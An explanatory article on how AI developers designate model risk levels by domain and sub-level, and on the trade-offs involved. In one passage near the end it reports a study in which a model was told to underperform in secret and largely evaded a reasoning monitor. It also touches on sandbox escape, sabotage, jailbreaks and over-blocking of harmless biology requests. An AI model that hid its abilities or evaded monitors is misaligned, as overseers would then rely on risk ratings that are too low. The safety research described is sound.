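# Finer-grained, domain-specific and continuous designations of AI risk

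## What a risk designation does and what coarse levels leave out

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its most capable models for and what it does when it finds them. After testing, many developers give the model a risk designation, an official label such as "High" or "ASL-3". These labels are ranked, and each rank is called a level. Higher levels call for stronger safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filters that catch misuse, limits on who gets access, and security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run.

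Anthropic adopted the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such frameworks. The frameworks have few risk levels (OpenAI's now has two and Microsoft's has four), so very different models can get the same label. Most proposals for finer designations respond to this problem.

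### From a threat scenario to a release decision

Designating a risk begins with a threat scenario, a causal story in which a model helps bring about a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable with tests, and severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

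The developer derives a capability threshold from the scenario: an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

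These are descriptions in words, so testers have to find measurements that track them. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of how well it automated acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. Someone then has to judge whether the results show that the model has the described ability. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

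Release depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. A promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability is called an if-then commitment.

In 2026, OpenAI took one model through the later steps in less than a month. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still under development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level, making Astra the first model OpenAI had designated Critical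 for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, still at Critical, with what *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. So the level determined how much protection the model needed, and OpenAI decided whether to release it to the public by judging those protections separately.

Engineers in older industries would recognise only part of this procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the usual stages of risk management as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Analysis means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and evaluation means comparing the result with a criterion fixed beforehand. A capability threshold stands in for that calculation. A developer can establish that a model would help a novice make a weapon without estimating how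 many novices would try or how many would succeed.

### The two ladders that set the pattern

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 1.0 (2023), introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 covered systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its own Claude 2, covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities whose information was either too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic measured as 50 percent success on a set of autonomy tasks. Because either condition was enough, someone who knew only that a model was ASL-3 could not tell whether the concern was misuse or autonomy.

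Anthropic modelled the scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which prescribe how laboratories must handle dangerous organisms. According to the policy, the comparison fails at the upper levels, because the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens while the higher ASLs were meant for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined levels only up to ASL-3 and promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In its announcement, Anthropic compared this approach to the testing of cars and aircraft before they are sold.

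Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a different scale. OpenAI applied its four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) separately to cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The company planned to score each model in every category before and after adding safeguards. The framework defined the CBRN levels as follows:

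| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine | No special restriction |
| Medium | Give experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | No special restriction |
| High | Let an expert develop a new threat, or meaningfully help anyone with basic training to create a threat | Tighter security, and no release until safeguards bring the score down to Medium |
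| Critical | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, meaningfully help anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the making of one unaided | No further development until safeguards bring the score down to High |

Both companies have since changed how they use these levels. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds with the safeguards each one calls for, adds regular public Risk Reports, and keeps "ASL" only as a name for safeguards already in place. OpenAI still uses its 2025 framework, which dropped the Low and Medium levels, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

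In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in its safety policy before reaching the one below. It explained in the policy's change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

### Four jobs for one label

Developers use a designation to trigger safeguards, inform outsiders, bind themselves, and compare models. Each purpose favours a different number of levels.

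To trigger safeguards, a developer needs one risk level for each distinct set of protections it can put in place, plus one for models that need nothing extra. Anthropic came close to this idea in its first policy, explaining in a footnote that "ASL-3" primarily refers to a set of safety measures and that calling a model "ASL-3" is shorthand. OpenAI's 2023 scale had one more level than this purpose required, since neither release nor development depended on whether a model was Low or Medium. By the companies' own accounts, levels have worked best for triggering safeguards. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its policy, credits the ASL-3 standard with leading it to build classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content. It activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

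Outsiders need a label that can be explained in a sentence. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), told readers that "critical" meant the model could potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems. A newspaper reader can keep two or three such definitions apart, but probably not fifteen. A simple label also has to rest on evidence that other people accept. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it admits that its own uncertainty weakened its case to everyone else.

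A developer's commitment is binding only if someone else can tell when the developer has broken it. That favours very few thresholds, perhaps only one, each with a fixed consequence. But having few levels does not guarantee a binding commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework has only two, and Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), still judged that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance the safeguards must give. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

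Law has begun to supply some of the missing force. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and lets them use several tiers of threshold if they wish. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds a condition about the ladder itself: at least one risk tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The reason is easy to see from Astra, which already stands at the top of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale. A successor twice as capable would get the same label, and no further promise would take effect. (OpenAI keeps a separate set of tiers for legal purposes in a second document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.)

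The strongest reason for finer levels is to compare models. Two models at the same level get the same rating even if they are far apart, so anyone who wants to rank models or follow progress would prefer many levels or, better, a continuous score. Before Astra, OpenAI rated several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity, and that label doesn't show how they rank against each other. Comparing models across companies is even harder because companies define the same label differently. Microsoft's "High" for CBRN weapons includes meaningful help to an expert in developing a novel threat, while OpenAI's "High" for biology and chemistry mentions only novices and known threats.

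A scale of two to five levels is thus a compromise. It is tolerable for triggering safeguards and for headlines, but poor for comparison. More levels would help with comparison, but they would also give developers more boundaries to argue over and the public more labels to learn.

### What two models on one level can hide

A developer has designated two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, High for biology. The main test has 100 tasks, and the developer treats a score of 60 as the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help. Alder scores 61 and Birch scores 94. Of every 100 determined attempts at misuse, 40 get past Alder's safeguards and one gets past Birch's.

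Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt with each model. Suppose also that a person who gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with Alder's help and a 1 in 500 chance with Birch's. The expected number of disasters a year is the number of attempts, times the share that get through, times the chance of success:

- Alder: 100 × 0.40 × 0.0001 = 0.004, or one in 250 years.
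- Birch: 100 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.002, or one in 500 years.
- Birch with Alder's safeguards: 100 × 0.40 × 0.002 = 0.08, or one in about 12 years.

Birch is far more capable than Alder but, as released, half as dangerous. If Birch's safeguards degraded to the level of Alder's, it would become forty times more dangerous, and its label would stay the same. A third model that scored 59 would not receive the designation, although it would be almost indistinguishable from Alder. OpenAI's two-column scorecard from 2023 might have roughly captured the difference in safeguards. It would not have shown the gap between Alder's 61 and Birch's 94, and neither column had a place for how confident the testers were in either score.

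The alternatives to coarse levels fall into five families. The first uses finer levels, either separate ones for each domain of risk or sub-levels within a level. The second adds the assessor's confidence to the label, to distinguish a precautionary designation, which a developer assigns because it cannot rule out a capability, from a confirmed one, which rests on evidence that the model has it. The third scores capability, safeguards and residual risk separately. The fourth would replace the described ability with a numerical estimate of the probability of a harm, or of its probability and severity together. A developer could compare that estimate with a risk threshold, the most risk it will accept, or use it to sort models into tiers defined by expected harm. The fifth keeps the levels and adds alarms and running measures. An alarm might be based on an alert threshold (a test result set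 safely below the danger point), growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), the months since the last full assessment, or the speed at which capability is rising.

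## Separate levels for biology, cyberattack and autonomous research

One way to make a designation finer is to give a model a separate level for each domain of risk. A model might rate high for cyberattack and low for biology, with different safeguards for each. OpenAI scored its categories separately from the start, while Anthropic first gave each model a single ASL and switched to separate levels a year later.

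### How "ASL" stopped describing models

Until October 2024, "ASL-3" meant both a kind of model and the safeguards that such a model needed. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the term to the safeguards. The new version listed capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic said it wanted to apply safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

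Under Anthropic's first policy, success at half of the autonomy tasks was enough to require the whole ASL-3 standard. Version 2.0 made that result a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. It would not automatically apply the ASL-3 standard, because it had concluded that autonomy at that level didn't require it.

With the thresholds separated, Anthropic could revise one without changing the others. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two and added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The July 2026 version has four thresholds. The first two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that helps people with basic technical training make non-novel weapons and one for AI that replaces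 the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough trust and access to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research.

Separate thresholds do not always have separate safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to use protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it already uses for non-novel weapons, and to apply them to a wider range of uses.

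### The domains and their levels

OpenAI's three domains, which it calls Tracked Categories, are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for a model that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for one that creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so.

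| Domain | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Lets experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the making of a threat unaided | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (includes radiological and nuclear threats) |
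| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | *Acceleration*: has substantially sped up AI progress. *Automation*: can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
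| Manipulation | No level | No level | *Exploratory*: changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. The two so far are for CBRN threats and for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its own circumstances and get around basic oversight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses CBRN risk against both the critical and the tracked level.

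*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, places models in a green, yellow or red zone in each of seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. In the green zone, routine deployment with monitoring is acceptable. A model that crosses the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If it crosses the red line, which marks what the laboratory considers intolerable, development or deployment should stop. None of the models the laboratory tested in 2025 were in a red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion, and all were green for cyber offence and AI research.

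### Three levels for one model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

The cybersecurity rating rests partly on trials in which Astra broke into well-defended software with almost no human direction. In biology, Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for High, once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. For example, it scored 56 percent on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, where the threshold was 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It passed none of the four current tests for Critical. In AI self-improvement, it scored 78 percent, below OpenAI's threshold for High, on a test built around real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced researchers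 hours or days to fix.

Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cyberattack test but no better on two biology tests, so one number would fit it badly. The cyberattack test involved breaking through software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its models. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. The two models tied at about 0.53 (the threshold is 0.60) on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, which OpenAI uses as a proxy for dangerous biological design. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Astra on a test of predicting how a virus would evolve.

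Three weeks after Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both are High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but below High for self-improvement, so their profiles differ from Astra's in only one entry. OpenAI gave them the safeguards it had designed for their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

### From several levels to one set of safeguards

A profile leaves open how to turn several levels into a decision about one model, which can be called the aggregation problem. Suppose that below High counts as 0, High as 1 and Critical as 2. Astra's average is (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1, the same as that of a model rated High in every domain. Averaging would let Astra's lower level in research offset its danger in cyberattack. Taking the highest level gives Astra a 2, which is more cautious, but a model rated Critical in every domain would also get 2.

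OpenAI's card assigns Astra no overall level, and it's hard to see what one would add. Readers who want a single level can take the highest of the card's three entries, but if the card gave only that level, they couldn't infer the other two.

Aggregating the levels matters because the required safeguards differ by category. Under OpenAI's framework, a High level in self-improvement calls only for stronger security. High in biology and chemistry calls for stronger security and for safeguards against misuse before outside release. High in cybersecurity calls for both of these, plus safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use.

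Some safeguards can follow these divisions closely. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous biology and dangerous hacking under separate policies, and it can switch on a stricter boundary in each domain for riskier settings. It also runs separate access programmes for security professionals and life-science organisations, with different entry requirements. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. Through the security programme, it completed 92 percent. Approval for that programme does not relax the restrictions on biology. Astra is Critical for cybersecurity, and a rule that applied the strictest level everywhere would have restricted biologists because of the model's ability to attack web browsers. Instead, it remains usable for ordinary biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested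 the safeguards, found that Astra allowed 95.3 percent of harmless biology requests.

Other safeguards, such as the security of a model's weights, can't be set separately for each domain, because a thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities. Google DeepMind recommends a level of weight security for each critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND: "2+" (level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals) for CBRN threats, cyberattack and manipulation, level 3 for accelerating AI research, and level 4 for automating it. For cyberattack, the company argues that security above 2+ would probably not justify the harm to innovation. But if the same model could also automate AI research, the company would recommend level 4 for its weights.

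So the highest level still determines the safeguards that protect the model as a whole. In response to Astra, for example, OpenAI monitored the model's work inside the company, encrypted its saved versions and tightened access to them. It also extended similar monitoring, which looks for signs of misalignment, to nearly all the work that Astra does with tools outside the company, and says this takes significant compute. A chemist who asks Astra to analyse a spreadsheet is therefore covered by a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced largely because of hacking.

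Analysing the domains separately can still help a developer set a shared standard. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, arguing separately for weapons and AI research that the threat did not justify the extra security. The weapons scenario involved large numbers of people getting unfiltered access, which Anthropic considered more likely to come from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft by an employee. The AI research scenario involved a model sabotaging the company from within, which generally did not depend on stolen weights.

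### When two abilities combine

Separate levels can miss a danger that depends on abilities in two domains. A hypothetical plot might require both a computer break-in and difficult laboratory work. Without AI, each step has a 10 percent chance of success, and a model raises each to 30 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plot succeeds rises from 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). Testers in each domain would see a threefold increase and might reasonably place it below their threshold, even though the plot had become nine times as likely to succeed.

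The frameworks address a few combinations. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber capability that could also carry out long plans without human direction might get past the company's sandboxes and monitors. That would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk, including biological risks. Google DeepMind treats AI research as a factor that can raise the risk of both misuse and misalignment, and since April 2026 it has put AI research and misalignment in one domain.

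OpenAI's framework is less complete, because cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching a level triggers safeguards against misalignment, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This seems to be a gap, since a model that does much of a company's AI research would have good opportunities to tamper with its successors. OpenAI partly closes the gap elsewhere by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response if a model combines long-range autonomy with High or Critical capability in any category.

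Testers have also begun to measure abilities that span domains. SecureBio had AI agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers, which takes skill in both biology and AI research. According to OpenAI's card, a version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports the result under biology, and no entry in the profile covers the two skills combined.

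### What separate levels cost

Two risks rated "High" in the same profile need not be comparable, though a reader will naturally assume they are. OpenAI's High for biology describes help towards a weapon, while its High for self-improvement describes a good research assistant and serves mainly as a signal to prepare for Critical. Google DeepMind labels all five of its critical levels "level 1" but recommends three different degrees of security for them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's colours are more consistent, because each colour stands for the same response in every area, but two yellow ratings need not represent equal expected harm.

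Levels are even harder to compare between companies. OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses it for the main threshold in each domain. Google DeepMind's critical level for CBRN threats is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical because it concerns actors with low to medium resources. In AI research, a model that is a very useful assistant could reach OpenAI's High but not Google DeepMind's lowest critical level, which requires that AI progress has already sped up substantially.

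Developers assign levels only to the harms on their own lists, and the lists differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, of which Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while NVIDIA's included large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cyberattack is the only domain in which OpenAI has declared a model Critical, but Anthropic's current list has no threshold for it. Anthropic's Risk Reports can still cover threats outside the list.

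Persuasion has been the most disputed omission. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that much of the answer to AI persuasion has to come from society but argued that OpenAI should still track it. The same persuasive model could now be rated yellow in Shanghai, reach an exploratory level at Google DeepMind, and have no persuasion rating at OpenAI.

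A more serious omission is evidence about whether the profile itself is reliable. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming in secret. Astra did this on instruction, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it is better behaved than its predecessor. But if a model hid its abilities, every level in its profile could be too low. OpenAI classes such underperformance as a Research Category, an area that it studies without assigning levels, so the finding does not appear in Astra's three ratings. Google DeepMind at least includes a related ability in its profile, with a tracked level for stealth.

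These omissions are a reason to add domains, but each new domain takes a lot of work. For Astra's three ratings, OpenAI used about 19 current sets of test problems, along with expert-led trials and work by outside testers. It also retired several older tests, some because models now scored too high for the results to be informative. Each test used in setting a level needs its own threshold, which can be hard to justify. OpenAI admits that thresholds are difficult to set for three of its four current tests of Critical biological capability. It chose preliminary ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

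## Splitting a level into sub-levels

Splitting a level into sub-levels can separate two very different models that have the same level in the same domain, which domain-specific levels alone can't do. In the earlier example, Alder scored 61 and Birch scored 94, and both were in High. A second boundary at 80 would put Alder in the lower part of High and Birch in the upper part, so the developer could require more protection for Birch.

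In spring 2025, about two weeks apart, Anthropic added boundaries of this kind and OpenAI removed some.

### The research threshold

Anthropic's March 2025 revision left it with two thresholds for AI research and two for weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published that May, paired each threshold with a response:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
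|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing the weights, and probably a written case too |
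| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon | ASL-3 security and ASL-3 safeguards against misuse |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams | Probably ASL-4 for both, which Anthropic had not yet specified |

The two research thresholds deal with different dangers. An automated junior researcher might sabotage the company's work, so Anthropic would have to argue that its models were unlikely to do this. A model that sped up the whole field would be worth a government's effort to steal, so it called for much stronger security. With only one threshold, Anthropic would have had to either prepare for theft by governments too early or make its argument about sabotage too late.

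AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, so the numbers in the names do not always match the ASLs. This fits the reason Anthropic gave in March for dropping its promise to define each level in advance, which was that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that keeping the promise would have added needless complexity. Anthropic would have had to decide which weapons threshold belonged on the same level as which research threshold, although a model might reach one long before the other. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is more flexible, but Anthropic no longer guarantees that the next set of tests will exist before anyone needs them.

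The autonomy checkpoint, which had replaced an automatic trigger in 2024, was set below both research thresholds. A model reached it by completing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considered any model that fell short of the checkpoint to be below both thresholds, so one fairly simple set of tests could rule out two abilities that are much harder to measure. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would start testing for the full thresholds and share an update on its progress. It would also aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place by then, though the checkpoint did not require it.

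Such a checkpoint can rule out the higher thresholds only while models fail it. By February 2026, Anthropic was judging directly whether models had reached AI R&D-4. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already reduced its dependence on that judgement when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report serves much the same purpose as the written case that AI R&D-4 would have required, but to decide whether a report is needed, Anthropic only has to compare the new model with an old one.

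The current policy no longer mentions the entry-level researcher. Sabotage has its own threshold, and automated research has a single one. A model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic adds that it may be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding versions of the same protections, which would be another split.

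### Known weapons and novel ones

In its system cards, Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind.

The revised definition of CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the best AI models of 2023, this team would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to build a weapon. A newer model reaches CB-2 if it lets the team complete the whole project without such a specialist and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

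This definition specifies the attacker, the baseline and the harm, which should make the boundary easier to test. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that it covers only whether a model can substitute for experts and leaves out other ways the model could help. The 2025 threshold for state programmes listed several, including substantially accelerating existing work. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the safety document for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the model could save even experts substantial time. A large enough saving could have counted towards the 2025 threshold, but under the new definition it counts only if the team no longer needs the expert.

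Both the user and the weapon change from CB-1 to CB-2. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast of when AI will reach dangerous abilities, treats these changes separately. It predicts that AI will be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons in late 2026 and novices in early 2028. The later step would enable far more people to develop novel weapons, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives it a separate level.

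Reaching the upper threshold also has weaker consequences for Anthropic than it used to. In 2025, the company expected that a model able to help state weapons programmes would need ASL-4 safeguards. For CB-2, it now plans to widen its existing protections, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It includes security near level 4 on RAND's scale only in its recommendations for the industry as a whole, which it says it cannot commit to following alone, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Moving from CB-1 to CB-2 therefore changes Anthropic's recommendations for the industry much more than its own plans.

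### OpenAI removes two levels

OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its framework in April 2025 because, according to its change log, they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two remaining levels as clear thresholds that map to specific commitments.

The change kept every safeguard but removed the requirement that safeguards bring a High model down to Medium before release. No level now marks the point at which they are good enough.

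Another reason Mowshowitz regretted losing the lower levels was that they had helped him think about how capable different models were, on a scale from 0.0 for no danger to 4.0 for a model that nobody should train further. But he acknowledged that by 2025 every decent model would be at least Medium, so he could learn little about a new model from that label. A continuous score would help him compare models better than restoring one or two labels would.

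OpenAI later set a new, unnamed boundary at the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several models it had rated High for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI requires whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The system looks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

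The boundary at Sol works like a sub-level because it can separate models with the same official rating and has its own consequence, in this case monitoring. Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work it covers, which is a good reason not to apply it to every weaker model. But an outsider would struggle to check whether OpenAI had followed the rule, because OpenAI does not define "Sol capability".

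### How narrower levels increase mistakes

Each new boundary gives testers another chance to put a model on the wrong side. A simple calculation shows how quickly these mistakes accumulate. It assumes that models' true scores are spread evenly over a level of width *w*, and that the measured score is the true score plus a normally distributed error whose standard deviation *s* is small compared with *w*.

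A model whose true score is a distance *d* below the upper boundary ends up too high if its error is greater than *d*. Averaging that probability over the whole level gives the share of models placed too high:

(1/*w*) × ∫ P(error > *d*) d*d* = (1/*w*) × *s*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4 *s*/*w*

The integral runs from zero to infinity. Strictly, it should stop at *w*, but errors that large are so rare that the difference is negligible. By symmetry, the same share ends up too low, so the total in the wrong level is about 0.8 *s*/*w*.

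If *s* is 2 points, about 16 percent of the models in a 10-point level belong in a different level. Splitting the 10-point level into two 5-point levels raises the figure to about 32 percent. Half of these misplaced models get weaker safeguards than they need.

Mistakes between narrow levels matter less when each level adds only a little protection. If each sub-level added a small, equal amount, halving the width would double the number of mistakes but halve the harm from each, so the total harm would stay the same. Some safeguards can be added in small steps, such as the range of questions that a filter blocks, but security against a foreign government cannot. A developer that has publicly promised to act at a boundary can also end up in a dispute over a single point.

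Splitting a level also achieves less if developers are cautious. A developer might treat a model as having crossed the next boundary if it scores within two standard deviations of it, or 4 points in this example. This rule would apply to the top 40 percent of a level 10 points wide but the top 80 percent of a sub-level 5 points wide, so most models in the lower sub-level would get the safeguards of the upper one anyway.

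Biological risk has no 100-point scale, so the real error is probably larger and is harder to estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that public biology benchmarks saturate quickly, with models soon scoring near the maximum. A saturated test can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, wherever the developer draws the boundary. Assessors may also disagree about the same evidence, as they do when they rate software vulnerabilities.

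### When a sub-level is worth having

A sub-level seems worth having if evaluations can distinguish it from its neighbours and it leads to a different action. The first condition comes from the calculation and the second from OpenAI's reason for dropping Low and Medium. CB-2 has had trouble with both conditions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same judgement, largely because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Specific weaknesses are reasonable grounds for ruling out an ability, but they don't show how close a model is to the boundary, and the argument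 fails once a model overcomes them. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties and run larger trials with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced in May.

So far, the boundary between CB-1 and CB-2 has not changed which safeguards these models get. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 met CB-1 and fell short of CB-2, but added protections for both levels. It then used the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This is defensible when the tests are so uncertain, and it puts Anthropic in a similar position to the cautious developer whose safety margin takes up most of a narrow level.

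The caution also caused false alarms for ordinary users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests to reduce these false alarms. Anthropic continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

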